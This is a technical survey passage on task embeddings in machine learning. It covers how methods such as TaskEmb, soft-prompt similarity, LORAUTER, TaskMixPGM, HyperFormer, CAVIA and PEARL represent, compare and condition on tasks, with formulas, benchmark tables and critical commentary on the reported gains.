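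*Task Grouping for Automated Multi-Task Machine Learning via Task Affinity Prediction* (2023) instead measures how much joint training reduces prediction error compared with separate training, for pairs and larger groups. It trains a predictor on those measurements and uses the predictor to guide a randomised search over groupings. Both methods measure the effect of joint training directly, so they don't have to assume that similar tasks train well together.

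### Text embeddings and Fisher embeddings for language tasks

Vu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring and Predicting Transferability across NLP Tasks*, brought task embeddings to language. They used 33 datasets: 11 for text classification or regression, 11 for question answering and 11 for sequence labelling, in which a model labels each word, for example with its part of speech. For every ordered pair, they fine-tuned BERT on the source and then on the target. They define the gain as

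$$g_{s\to t}=\frac{p_{s\to t}-p_t}{p_t}$$

where $p_t$ is performance on the target without the source and $p_{s\to t}$ is performance with it.

They ran each pair in three data regimes, using either all of a task's training data ("full") or 1,000 random examples ("limited"). In full-to-limited transfer, for example, the source dataset is full and the target dataset is limited. They repeated each limited-data experiment 20 times and averaged the results, because fine-tuning BERT on little data is unstable.

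The best source task from the target's own class improved performance by an average of 5.4% when both tasks had full training data, and by 47.0% when the target's data was limited. Both figures use the best source identified in hindsight, so a method that has to choose in advance can at most match them. Some of the best pairs were hard to explain. For example, part-of-speech tagging was a very good source for DROP, a question-answering dataset, when DROP's training data was limited.

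Vu and colleagues built two embeddings to predict these results. They computed the first, TextEmb, by running every input through pretrained BERT, averaging the final-layer vectors over each input's tokens, and then averaging the results over the dataset. TextEmb doesn't use the labels, so it mainly describes the text.

Vu and colleagues adapted *Task2Vec* to BERT to make TaskEmb, an embedding built from the diagonal of the empirical Fisher. They first fine-tuned the whole network on the task, whereas *Task2Vec* freezes the features. They did this because it matched measured transfer better when data was scarce. They computed a separate vector for each of several parts of BERT, such as the token embeddings and the attention layers. These vectors range in length from 768 to millions of numbers. For each part, they ranked the source tasks by cosine similarity to the target task, then scored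 each source by summing $1/(60+r)$ over its positions $r$ in these rankings.

They judged the rankings in two ways. One is the average position of the source that actually helped most. The other is normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which scores the whole ranking. It starts from

$$\mathrm{DCG}=\sum_i\frac{2^{\,rel_i}-1}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

where $rel_i$ is target performance after training on the source in position $i$, and divides by the same sum for the ideal order. The third position counts half as much as the first. A perfect ranking scores 100%, but a poor one can also score well if all the sources help about equally. On sequence labelling with full data, ranking sources by dataset size scored 91.6% even though it put the best source at position 19.2 out of 32 on average, which is worse than chance.

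The table gives the average position of the best source among all 32 candidates. A random order would give 16.5.

| Regime (source to target) | Target class | Largest dataset first | TextEmb | TaskEmb | Both embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full to full | Classification/regression | 8.5 | 13.1 | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| | Question answering | 13.8 | 6.8 | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| | Sequence labelling | 19.2 | 10.4 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
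| Full to limited | Classification/regression | 9.8 | 8.6 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| | Question answering | 13.6 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| | Sequence labelling | 20.3 | 8.5 | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| Limited to limited | Classification/regression | n/a | 13.2 | 11.6 | 11.4 |
| | Question answering | n/a | 7.6 | 7.5 | 7.0 |
| | Sequence labelling | n/a | 10.1 | 5.5 | 5.3 |

TaskEmb beats TextEmb in every row, but the difference is tiny within question answering. Most of the useful information there seems to be in the text, which TextEmb captures without labels. Labels matter far more for sequence labelling, where seven of the datasets come from the Penn Treebank, a collection of annotated text, so their text alone can't distinguish them well.

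TaskEmb also appears to contain some information about domain. Adding TextEmb to it raises the best source's rank by at most about one place, which Vu and colleagues take as a sign that the two overlap. Their two-dimensional map of TextEmb groups datasets with the same origin, including the seven from the Penn Treebank. Their map of TaskEmb keeps some of that grouping but places two part-of-speech datasets from different sources closer together.

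### How much of the gain is really similarity?

When the candidates came only from the target's own class, dataset size compared much better with TaskEmb. For question answering with full data, both methods put the best source at position 3.2 out of 10. With limited target data, size did slightly better, at 2.3 against 2.5. Much of TaskEmb's advantage over size in the table therefore comes from identifying a task's class, which a person could do without an embedding.

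In the limited-to-limited regime, nearly every source has 1,000 examples, so size cannot explain why some sources transfer better than others. SQuAD-2, the largest question-answering dataset in the study, was almost always the best source within its class when its full data was available. With only 1,000 examples, it was no longer the best source for any target, so its advantage had apparently come from its size.

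TaskEmb still did better than chance in this regime. On average, it ranked the best source within the target's class 2.5 out of 10 for sequence labelling, 3.6 for question answering and 4.2 for classification and regression, where chance is 5.5. So similarity has some predictive value that size can't explain, though more for some classes than others.

The weak result for classification may have to do with the sources. With equal amounts of data, STS-B, where the task is to give a numerical score for how similar two sentences are, was the best source for six of the eleven targets. Four of those six were about whether one sentence follows from another, even though the candidate sources included larger datasets for that same task. Vu and colleagues suggest that a model may learn more from predicting a number than from choosing a label. Neither embedding captured STS-B's general usefulness.

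*Task2Vec*'s asymmetric distance was designed to favor such sources, but Vu and colleagues used the symmetric cosine and left asymmetric measures for later work. Their two baselines, dataset size and the slope of the source's learning curve, rank the sources the same way for every target. A stronger baseline would rank each source by its average benefit to the other targets. If TaskEmb beat this baseline, it would show that the match between source and target matters beyond the quality of the source.

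The results also depend on the set-up. With full data, TaskEmb ranked the best source task from the target's own class at an average position of 2.8 out of 10 for classification and regression, and 3.2 for question answering. In the similar test by Li and colleagues, ordinary Fisher embeddings did worse on both groups of tasks.

### Trained prompts as embeddings

A Fisher embedding requires another pass over the data after training to collect gradients. When fine-tuning trains only a small set of parameters, those parameters can serve as the embedding with no extra calculation. SPoT (Soft Prompt Transfer), from a 2022 paper also led by Vu, trains a soft prompt for each task, finds the source prompt most similar to the target's, and starts the target's final training from that prompt. Zhou and colleagues extended the idea in 2022 to other small sets of trained parameters, including LoRA adapters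 and bias terms.

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effectiveness and Consistency of Task Selection in Intermediate-Task Transfer Learning*, compared SPoT's similarity measure with simpler ways of choosing a source. If a prompt for task 1 consists of $N$ vectors $e^1_1,\dots,e^1_N$, the measure is the cosine between the averages of the two prompts:

$$\mathrm{sim}(t^1,t^2)=\cos\!\Big(\tfrac1N\sum_i e^1_i,\;\tfrac1N\sum_j e^2_j\Big)$$

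They trained prompts of 100 vectors for T5-base, a text model, and tested transfer from each of 13 source tasks to each of 10 target tasks. They used three random seeds per pair, for a total of 390 transfer runs. Besides NDCG, they report regret, the percentage of performance lost by using a method's top-ranked source task instead of the best one.

| How to choose the source | Regret (lower is better) | NDCG (higher is better) |
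|---|---|---|
| At random | 2.89 | 77.89 |
| Largest dataset | 2.78 | 78.00 |
| Average sentence embedding (best version) | 2.32 | 79.26 |
| Soft-prompt similarity | 2.04 | 81.85 |

Soft-prompt similarity ranks first on both measures, but a random ranking scores nearly 78. Average task performance without transfer was 77.2 points. Transfer from a random source added 0.38 points, and transfer from the largest dataset added 0.52. Choosing the source with the most similar prompt added 0.91, about half a point more than choosing at random.

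For question answering, taking the largest dataset had a regret of 0.88, compared with 1.02 for prompt similarity. For multiple-choice tasks the figures were 1.44 and 1.67. Lin and colleagues conclude that task embeddings need improvement for tasks that require reasoning. (Their overall regret is higher than the regret in any of their task groups, so they must have calculated the two differently, and only comparisons within each set are safe.)

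Averaging 100 vectors into one can erase differences between prompts. Lin and colleagues therefore propose matching the vectors individually. For each vector in the target's prompt, their method finds the source vector with the largest inner product, then averages these maxima:

$$\mathrm{sim}(t,s)=\frac1N\sum_i\max_j\; e^t_i\cdot e^s_j$$

In a made-up example, task A's prompt contains the vectors $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, and task B's contains $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$. Both prompts average to zero, so their averages can't be used to distinguish the tasks. Matching gives A a similarity of 1 with itself and 0 with B. In the experiment, matching raised NDCG to 82.5, less than one point above averaging.

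Transfer results also varied greatly between training seeds. The spread across sources was widest for some of the smaller targets, such as COPA (400 training examples) and CB (250), where people most need a good source. If a different seed can change which source is best, the ranking that an embedding has to predict is uncertain, and differences of a point or less between methods are weak evidence.

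### Comparing tasks embedded with different models

All these comparisons use vectors from one model, or from copies that began with the same weights, because positions in vectors from separately trained networks don't correspond. For example, swapping two filters in a layer, together with their connections, leaves a network's predictions unchanged but swaps two entries in its Fisher embedding. Soft prompts have a similar limitation, since they are meaningful only as inputs to one model.

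Cao, You and colleagues (2023), in *AUTOTRANSFER*, had to deal with this because they worked on graphs, such as molecules or networks of users. Graph datasets have no common input format, so no single pretrained probe can process all of them. Their solution is to discard the information about individual weights and keep only a summary of the Fisher matrix $F$:

$$\alpha=\frac{m_2}{m_1^2},\qquad m_1=\frac1n\mathrm{tr}[F],\qquad m_2=\frac1n\mathrm{tr}[F^2]$$

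where $n$ is the number of weights. The ratio shows how concentrated the sensitivity is. If four directions in weight space have equal sensitivities of 1, $\alpha$ is 1. If one has a sensitivity of 4 and the others have none, $\alpha$ is 4. Multiplying every sensitivity by a constant leaves $\alpha$ unchanged.

A single value of $\alpha$ gives little information about a task, so Cao and colleagues calculate it for a fixed set of network designs. For each design they take several random initialisations, train only the last layer on the task and average the results. The averages, one per design, form a vector of the same length for every task. They then train a small function to map this vector to the final embedding, so that two tasks are close together if the same designs tend to do well on both.

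The resulting distances have a Kendall correlation of 0.43 with the similarity of the tasks' model rankings. Kendall correlation measures how often two rankings put a pair in the same order, and without ties 0.43 means they agree on about 71% of pairs. Cao and colleagues report that starting an architecture search from the designs that worked on nearby tasks cut the number of architectures to explore by about a factor of ten. Embedding a new task takes little compute, but only because the learned function was trained on data from an existing bank of measurements, which covers 120,000 task and model combinations and took 16,128 GPU hours to build.

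### Sending queries to the right adapter

The model-sharing site Hugging Face hosts more than 2,300 LoRA adapters for Llama-2-7B. Someone running that model could use a different adapter for each query, but would need to know which one to use. *Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations* (Dhasade, Kermarrec and colleagues, 2026) presents LORAUTER, which uses task embeddings to choose an adapter without access to the adapters' training data.

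LORAUTER begins with a set of tasks, each with up to 200 labelled validation examples. It tests the adapters on each task and records the best one. To save computation, it first tests each adapter on a few examples, then drops the worst and tests the rest on more. It also embeds each task by averaging a sentence encoder's outputs over some of the task's queries.

When a new query $x$ arrives, LORAUTER embeds it with the same encoder and finds the most similar tasks, usually three. It then combines the adapters recorded for those tasks:

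$$h'=Wx+\sum_i w_iB_iA_ix$$

Here $W$ is the frozen weight matrix, $B_iA_i$ is the correction from adapter $i$, and the weights $w_i$ sum to 1 and increase with similarity. The sum combines the adapters' outputs for one query without merging the adapters into a permanent new set of weights.

Dhasade and colleagues tested this on 48 language tasks, each with its own adapter. They scored results as a percentage of the performance from always using the task's own adapter. With Llama-2-7B, LORAUTER scored 101.2% when that adapter was available. To test unseen tasks, they removed both the task and its adapter, and LORAUTER scored 88.4%, compared with 83.2% for LoraRetriever, the best earlier method. With the 13B model, the lead on unseen tasks was only 0.9 points (86.8% against 85.9%).

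They also replaced the 48 adapters with 1,567 public ones of unknown quality. Performance on unseen tasks fell slightly, to 85.7%. When the system had validation examples from the target task but no adapter trained on it, the public collection reached 89.6%.

Task similarity accounts for only part of this success. On unseen tasks with the 7B model, using only the best-matching adapter scored 81.8%, while combining three adapters weighted by similarity scored 88.4%. LoraRetriever's single best match scored 78.4%. The similarity weights didn't always help, since weighting the three adapters equally raised the score from 88.4% to 89.9%.

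The embedding is close to Vu and colleagues' TextEmb, because it averages representations of the inputs and ignores the answers. It doesn't need named tasks. When Dhasade and colleagues grouped the validation queries automatically by similarity, the best number of groups gave 101.5% on known tasks and 88.0% on unseen ones. LORAUTER can do well with such a simple embedding because it measures which adapter works best on the validation examples, rather than guessing from similarity, and uses the embedding only to decide which measurements apply to a query.

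### From task affinities to data proportions

Developers who fine-tune a general assistant usually train it on a mixture of many tasks, so they have to decide how much data to take from each. Chanda, Sureka and colleagues (2026), in *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations*, calculate the proportions from how well a model trained on one task predicts the answers of another. Their method, TaskMixPGM, starts by training a separate LoRA adapter on Qwen2-7B for each of 309 tasks. If $P_i$ is the model adapted to task $i$ and $D_i$ is held-out data from that task, the affinity between two tasks is

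$$S_{ij}=\tfrac12\left(\mathbb{E}_{D_j}\log\frac{P_i(y|x)}{P_j(y|x)}+\mathbb{E}_{D_i}\log\frac{P_j(y|x)}{P_i(y|x)}\right)$$

The affinity is zero if each model predicts the other task's data as well as the model trained on that data does. It is usually negative, averaging −0.43 per token, so a model trained on the wrong task typically gives the correct token about 65% as much probability as the model trained on the right one.

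This approach also measures pairs, with 95,481 combinations of model and task, but each combination only requires scoring some examples, so the number of training runs stays at 309. Computing the matrix took about 128 GPU hours.

TaskMixPGM then chooses proportions $p_i$, which add up to 1, to maximise

$$\beta\sum_i d_i\,p_i-\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{i,j}S_{ij}\,p_i\,p_j,\qquad d_i=\sum_jS_{ij}$$

The first term favours tasks with high total affinity to the rest, and the second penalises putting much data into pairs of similar tasks. Near-duplicate tasks tend to split one share of the data between them. With the measured affinities unchanged, the optimum would put all the data into a single task, so Chanda and colleagues add a large constant to each task's affinity with itself, which spreads the proportions out. The final mixture uses 206 of the 309 tasks.

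They fine-tuned three models on 25,000 or 50,000 examples and tested them on six benchmarks. TaskMixPGM scored highest in 32 of the 36 comparisons. Its average lead over the next-best method was 1.2 to 1.5 points for Qwen2-7B and Llama-2-7B, and 3.2 and 5.6 points for Qwen3.5-9B. All three models used the mixture calculated from Qwen2-7B, so the affinities from that model were also useful for training the other two.

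Chanda and colleagues rejected a measure that takes less compute, the cosine between the tasks' weight-difference vectors. On tasks from SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding benchmarks, a map of the cosines looked nearly uniform, while the prediction-based affinities formed clear groups. They compared the two maps visually and don't report training a model on a mixture built from cosines, so the result doesn't show how much worse such a mixture would perform.

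Their own analysis also raises doubts about how much the relations between particular tasks matter. They compared the final mixture with one based only on each task's total affinity $d_i$, adjusted to include the same number of tasks. The two mixtures allocate only 1.1% of the data differently. Removing the penalty for similar pairs reallocates 3.5%. The large constant helps explain this, because it is about 186 while a typical affinity is below 1 in absolute value, so it outweighs most differences between pairs.

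In practice, TaskMixPGM mostly favours a task when the models for many other tasks predict its data well. These are mainly broad reading-comprehension and question-answering tasks. It leaves out 103 specialised tasks, including 15 of the 17 from SuperGLUE. Chanda and colleagues warn that the method could also cut safety data or data in less common languages, and recommend checking the mixture for such gaps before using it.

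## Vectors that tell a shared network which task to do

If $x$ is the example that a network has to process, $z_i$ is the conditioning vector for task $i$, and $\theta$ stands for the weights that all the tasks share, the network computes

$$y=f(x,z_i;\theta)$$

The network can then answer "positive" for a sentence when given the sentiment vector and "grammatical" for the same sentence when given the grammar vector. Training puts into $z$ only what helps the network do the task. If $x$ already shows which task it belongs to, the network can do well without using $z$, and $z$ will then hold little information about the task.

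### Where the vector enters the network

The simplest option is to append $z$ to the input of a layer. If $h$ is the layer's original input, the output becomes

$$h'=g(Wh+Vz+b)$$

where $g$ is a nonlinear function and $W$, $V$ and $b$ are shared. For a given task, $Vz$ is the same for every example, so it acts as an extra bias.

Another option is to use $z$ to scale and shift a layer's features:

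$$h'=\gamma(z)\odot h+\beta(z)$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Researchers call this method feature-wise linear modulation (FiLM). A scale near zero switches a feature off for a task that doesn't need it.

A hypernetwork, which is a network that generates another network's weights, can give $z$ even more influence. Karimi Mahabadi, Dehghani and colleagues used one in HyperFormer, the system they describe in *Parameter-efficient Multi-task Fine-tuning for Transformers via Shared Hypernetworks* (2021). They started from a pretrained T5 and kept most of its weights frozen. Into each layer they inserted adapters, small modules that compute

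$$A_\tau(x)=\mathrm{LN}_\tau\big(U_\tau\,\mathrm{GeLU}(D_\tau x)\big)+x$$

$D_\tau$ compresses the hidden state $x$ from $h$ numbers to $d$, GeLU is a nonlinear function, $U_\tau$ expands the result back to $h$ numbers, and $\mathrm{LN}_\tau$ rescales it. Instead of training $U_\tau$ and $D_\tau$ separately for each task $\tau$, the hypernetwork generates them from a task embedding $I_\tau$ of 64 numbers:

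$$(U_\tau,D_\tau)=(W^U I_\tau,\;W^D I_\tau)$$

Because this step is linear, each generated adapter is a weighted sum of 64 shared ones, and the entries of $I_\tau$ are the weights. A more compact version, HyperFormer++, uses the same hypernetwork in every layer. It computes $I_\tau$ from the task's vector and learned vectors for the layer and the adapter's position in it, so adapters in different places still get different parameters.

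The saving comes from how the parameter counts grow. With $T$ tasks and $L$ layers in each half of T5, separate adapters need $4TL(2hd+2h)$ parameters. HyperFormer++ needs

$$t(T+4+2L)+8te+2t(2hd+2h)$$

where $t=64$ is the embedding size and $e=128$ is the width of the small network that computes $I_\tau$. For T5-base with eight tasks ($L=12$, $h=768$, $d=24$), this gives about 14.7 million parameters for separate adapters and 5.0 million for HyperFormer++. A ninth task would add another 1.8 million parameters to the first total but only 64 to the second.

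On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, HyperFormer++ averages 86.5 and separately trained adapters average 84.9. A fully fine-tuned T5 averages 84.7 with one model per task and 85.5 with one model for all tasks. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues credit the shared hypernetwork for large gains on small datasets such as RTE, where the score rises from 67.4 with separate fine-tuning to 75.4. But the jointly fine-tuned T5 also scores 75.4 on RTE, so joint training alone could explain that gain.

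In principle, a new task needs only a new vector. But when Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues tried learning only the vector from a few examples, this worked less well than also updating the hypernetwork. A likely reason is that the hypernetwork was trained on only eight tasks. It could learn to produce a good adapter for each of those eight vectors without learning to do so for the vectors between them, in which case the vectors mostly serve as labels for known tasks.

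No conditioning method is best in every setting. Lampinen and McClelland (2020), in *Transforming task representations to perform novel tasks*, found that using the task vector to generate weights through a hypernetwork worked better than giving it to the network as an extra input. In *Analysis and Prediction of NLP models via Task Embeddings*, Sileo and Moens (2021) compared two designs on 101 language tasks. Using the task vector to scale and shift features gave 79.7% accuracy, while using it to generate adapter matrices, as HyperFormer does, gave 75.6%. The adapters also differed in size, so the conditioning method may not explain the whole difference.

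### Fitting the vector by gradient descent

If a new task comes with a few labelled examples, one can keep the shared weights fixed and train only the task vector $z$. This works well only if the shared weights make $z$ easy to train. *Fast Context Adaptation via Meta-Learning* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2018) introduced CAVIA, a method that trains the shared weights for this purpose.

CAVIA has an inner and an outer update. The inner update starts from $z_0=0$ and takes a gradient step on a task's training examples:

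$$z_i=z_0-\alpha\nabla_z\,\mathcal L_i^{\text{train}}(z_0,\theta)$$

The outer update then changes the shared weights to reduce the loss on other examples from the same tasks, using the adapted vectors:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\beta\nabla_\theta\,\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\mathcal L_i^{\text{test}}(z_i,\theta)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are step sizes and $N$ is the number of tasks in the batch. Since $z_i$ depends on $\theta$, the outer gradient passes through the inner update. CAVIA therefore trains $\theta$ so that the network does well after a step on $z$. On a new task, CAVIA runs only the inner update.

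Zintgraf and colleagues first tested this on sine curves. Each task is to predict the height of a curve $A\sin(x+p)$ at a given position $x$, and tasks differ only in the amplitude $A$ and the phase $p$. The network isn't given $A$ or $p$. It uses ten points on the curve to fit $z$, then predicts the height at other positions.

A model built by hand shows why two numbers can be enough. Any of these curves can be written as

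$$A\sin(x+p)=a\sin x+b\cos x,\qquad a=A\cos p,\quad b=A\sin p$$

Suppose the shared weights compute $z_1\sin x+z_2\cos x$ and the target curve is $a\sin x+b\cos x$. If the training points are spread evenly over a full period, the gradient of the mean squared error at $z=(0,0)$ is $(-a,-b)$, so one gradient step with step size $\alpha=1$ gives exactly $z=(a,b)$. For the curve $2\sin(x+30^\circ)$, $z$ becomes $(1.73,\,1)$.

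CAVIA's network has to learn a solution from data, and its two numbers don't have to match these. The table shows CAVIA's mean squared error on 1,000 new curves for different sizes of $z$. MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), the method CAVIA builds on, adapts all of the network's roughly 1,600 weights to each task. To make the comparison fair, Zintgraf and colleagues gave MAML the same number of extra inputs as CAVIA.

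| Extra inputs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAVIA | n/a | 0.84 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| MAML | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

CAVIA's error falls by a factor of four between one number and two, and barely changes after that, which matches the two hidden properties of the task. Plots of the two-number version also show $z$ varying smoothly with amplitude and phase. (The paper gives the range of amplitudes as 0.1 to 0.5. This is probably a misprint for 0.1 to 5.0, because for such small curves, predicting zero everywhere would beat every result in the table.)

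Zintgraf and colleagues conclude that one can interpolate between tasks in this space. However, some points in the space are not original tasks. In the hand-built model, curves with amplitude 2 and phases of 0 and 180 degrees have the vectors $(2,0)$ and $(-2,0)$. Their midpoint, $(0,0)$, is a flat line, which isn't in the training set. For tasks that don't vary continuously, such as judging sentiment and checking grammar, the midpoint may not correspond to any meaningful task.

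Because CAVIA adapts so few numbers to each task, it depends more on the shared network. On Mini-ImageNet, where each task is to distinguish five kinds of object given one example of each, CAVIA adapts 100 numbers and MAML adapts more than 30,000. With 32 filters per layer, CAVIA scores 47.2% and MAML 48.1%. CAVIA's score rises to 51.8% with 512 filters per layer, but MAML's drops to 44.7% with just 64 filters, apparently because MAML overfits when it updates a larger network on so few images.

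### Inferring the vector from experience

A reinforcement learning agent, which learns from rewards, may have to act for a while on a new task before it can tell from the rewards what the task is. Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues (2019) developed PEARL for this situation in *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables*. PEARL trains an encoder that turns the agent's experience into a probability distribution over $z$, so it needs no gradient step on the new task.

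Each piece of experience $c_n$ consists of a state, an action, the reward and the next state. From each one, the encoder outputs a Gaussian with mean $\mu_n$ and variance $\sigma_n^2$, and PEARL multiplies them:

$$q(z\,|\,c_1,\dots,c_N)\propto\prod_{n=1}^N\mathcal N(z;\,\mu_n,\sigma_n^2)$$

Suppose $z$ is a single number and the agent has two pieces of experience. One gives a mean of 1 and a variance of 1 for $z$, and the other gives a mean of 3 and a variance of 1/3. Their precisions (one divided by the variance) are 1 and 3, which sum to 4, so the combined variance is 1/4 and the combined mean is $(1\times1+3\times3)/4=2.5$. The order of the experience doesn't affect the result, and the distribution narrows as more experience is added.

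On a new task, the agent first draws a $z$ from a standard Gaussian as a guess about the task and acts on it for a whole episode. After each episode, it updates the distribution and draws again. Rakelly and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot that has to find a goal somewhere on a semicircle and gets a reward only when it is close. PEARL began to adapt after about five attempts on average. A version that used a single best estimate of $z$ instead of a distribution could not solve the task, because it could not try one guess after another. In training, however, PEARL received rewards that also guided it when it was further from the goal.

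The encoder's training loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{critic}}+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|c)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big)$$

The critic is a network that predicts future reward from the state, the action and $z$. Rakelly and colleagues found that training the encoder to improve this prediction worked better than training it to reconstruct states and rewards. The KL term penalises information in $z$ that doesn't help the critic, which is meant to stop the encoder from memorising the training tasks. If $\beta$ were set too high, the distribution of $z$ would stay close to the standard Gaussian for every task, so $z$ would be mostly noise and the network would learn to ignore it.

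On six simulated robot benchmarks, PEARL needed 20 to 100 times less training experience than earlier methods, and its final performance was 50 to 100% higher on five of them. Part of the gain comes from reusing old experience to train the agent, which is possible because PEARL separates identifying the task from choosing actions. The 2026 survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* still describes PEARL as a landmark and a common point of comparison.

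Some of these benchmarks don't test whether $z$ works for new tasks. In one, a simulated cheetah has to run either forward or backward, so $z$ only has to indicate which of the two tasks it is. Zintgraf and colleagues, who also used this test, warn that some standard benchmarks need little adaptation.

### Embedding tasks through a population of agents

PEARL's vectors depend on the agent's experience of the task and aren't trained to have meaningful distances. *Learning Embeddings for Sequential Tasks Using Population of Agents* describes a method for comparing tasks directly. It treats two tasks as similar if an agent's result on one helps predict its result on the other. Let $O_i$ be 1 if an agent picked at random from a population solves task $i$, and 0 if it fails. The similarity is the mutual information

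$$I(O_i;O_j)=H(O_i)-H(O_i\,|\,O_j)$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If half the agents solve task $i$, and exactly the same agents solve task $j$, the mutual information is one bit. If the two results are independent, it is zero.

The population consists of snapshots taken while agents are learning. To make it more varied, some agents train with certain actions disabled or on a skewed mix of tasks. A neural network then learns an embedding $E_i$ for each task. If task 2 is more similar to task 1 than task 3 is, and task 4 is easier than task 5, the loss is

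$$\log\!\big(1+e^{\langle E_1,E_3\rangle-\langle E_1,E_2\rangle}\big)+\lambda\log\!\big(1+e^{\|E_4\|-\|E_5\|}\big)$$

The first term gives similar tasks a larger inner product, and the second gives harder tasks a longer vector. In one environment, an agent has to collect keys to open a door. Two tasks that both require the blue key have a larger inner product than two that share no key, and a task that requires one key has a shorter vector than one that requires two.

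This norm reflects the share of agents that succeed, so unlike the norm in *Task2Vec*, it doesn't grow with the size of a dataset. It does depend on which agents are in the population. Mutual information also fails to capture some relationships between tasks. A task that every agent solves, or that none does, has zero mutual information with all the others. And if agents solve one task exactly when they fail the other, the mutual information is as high as if the same agents solved both.

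### One transformer for 101 language tasks

Sileo and Moens assembled MetaEval, a collection of 101 English classification tasks that includes sentiment, grammar, ethics and puns. They trained one transformer, RoBERTa-base, jointly on all the tasks. Each task has its own final classifier and a vector of 32 numbers that scales and shifts the features inside shared adapters.

The conditioned model averages 79.7% accuracy, compared with 76.9% for 101 separately fine-tuned models. Replacing the learned vectors with projections of descriptive embeddings from Vu and colleagues lowers accuracy to 69.9% with TextEmb (the average of a dataset's text representations) and 67.5% with Fisher embeddings. So a vector that describes a task well does not necessarily work well for telling a network which task to do.

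In a two-dimensional map of the learned vectors, sentiment tasks form one cluster and grammar tasks another. To find out how much of this structure was due to chance, Sileo and Moens gave each task three vectors with different random starting values and trained them in the same run. For grammar tasks, a vector had another vector for the same task among its ten nearest neighbours 62% of the time. The rate was 32% for paraphrase detection and would be 1% for random vectors.

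Separate training runs agree less about which tasks are close together. For each task, we can compare its ten nearest neighbours in two runs by dividing the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct neighbours in the two lists combined. This overlap is 26% for emotion tasks and 14% for natural language inference, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. That is roughly four shared neighbours out of ten for emotion tasks and two or three for inference, compared with about one by chance. The map of tasks from a single run therefore shows some real structure, but many of the individual neighbours would change if the model were retrained.

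Sileo and Moens also used a simple classifier to predict properties of the tasks from their vectors. It identified the type of task 46% of the time, compared with 21% for always guessing the most common type. But it did no better than guessing at predicting whether a task uses one sentence or a pair. One possible reason is that this information is already available to the network from the input, so $z$ doesn't have to encode it.

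They then did the reverse and predicted a task's vector from its properties: its type, subject area, text length, number of training examples and whether it uses sentence pairs. For this test they removed all the GLUE tasks from training. They also shared label names across tasks so that the model could answer without a new classifier. The table gives accuracy on seven GLUE tasks when the model has no labelled examples from them. The last two columns separate QQP, which tests recognition of duplicate questions, from the other six.

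| Method | All seven | QQP | Other six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune RoBERTa on other tasks of the same type | 69.4 | 55.3 | 71.7 |
| Average the vectors of tasks of the same type | 68.2 | 57.0 | 70.1 |
| Predict the vector from properties, after joint training | 70.2 | 61.6 | 71.7 |
| Learn the effect of the properties during joint training | 70.4 | 71.1 | 70.3 |

Models trained on each task's own labels average 78.5%. Sileo and Moens conclude that predicting vectors is a workable way to handle new tasks, but it beats ordinary fine-tuning by only one point, and that gain comes entirely from QQP. Learning to predict a vector from a task's properties is also hard, because each task provides a single training example and there are only about a hundred tasks. Averaging vectors does slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning, so the average vector of a group of similar tasks isn't a reliable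 substitute for the vector of a new task in that group.

### Turning one task's vector into another's

A person who has always tried to win at poker can try to lose if asked. Lampinen and McClelland built a model that does something similar by transforming the vector for winning at poker into a vector for losing. They call such a transformation a meta-mapping.

Lampinen and McClelland's model builds a vector for each task, either from examples or from a short description such as "play poker". A hypernetwork then uses the vector to set the weights of the network that performs the task. When the vector comes from examples, they split each batch in two, build the vector from one part and measure the loss on the other. The loss would be high if the vector only encoded the specific examples in the first part, so training favours vectors that capture the rule.

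The model learns a meta-mapping in the same way, except that the inputs and outputs are task vectors. Suppose it has learned to win and lose at blackjack, hearts and rummy. In one training step, it might derive the "lose" transformation from the winning and losing vectors for hearts and rummy, apply it to the vector for winning at blackjack, and reduce the squared distance between the result and the vector for losing at blackjack. At test time, it applies the transformation to the vector for winning at poker, a game it has only been trained to win, and uses the resulting vector to play.

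Across card games, polynomials, image classification and simple reinforcement-learning tasks, the model often reached 80 to 90% of full performance on a new task without any data from that task. It could also perform some transformations it had not trained on, such as swapping a new pair of colours in a classification rule after learning to swap several other pairs.

Lampinen and McClelland prove that a simpler approach, adding the same offset to every vector as in analogies between word embeddings, is not enough. For example, one of their transformations multiplies a polynomial by a constant. If a polynomial's vector lists its coefficients, doubling $x$ means adding 1 to the coefficient of $x$, but doubling $10x$ means adding 10, so no single offset works for both.

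Training in meta-mapping pulls each transformed vector toward the vector of a real task, a safeguard that plain interpolation lacks. But meta-mapping works only if there are enough related pairs of tasks to learn from. A model that had seen winning and losing in only one game could treat "lose" as specific to that game.

### Generating adapters from descriptions

A written description can specify a task that isn't in any training set, and several systems give one to a hypernetwork as input. *Learning to Generate Task-Specific Adapters from Task Description* (2021) first fine-tunes a text model on descriptions joined to inputs, then trains a hypernetwork to generate adapters from the descriptions. *Task-Agnostic Low-Rank Adapters for Unseen English Dialects* (2023) generates a LoRA adapter for a dialect from a list of grammatical features, similar to the task properties in MetaEval, instead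 of from prose. *From Instance Training to Instruction Learning* (2024) generates LoRA adapters from instructions that can include demonstrations.

Charakorn and colleagues introduced Text-to-LoRA in 2025. As *PRISP* (2026) writes it, a hypernetwork $H_\psi$ takes a description $t$ and returns the two LoRA matrices for each of $L$ layers:

$$\{(A_t^\ell,B_t^\ell)\}_{\ell=1}^{L}=H_\psi(t)$$

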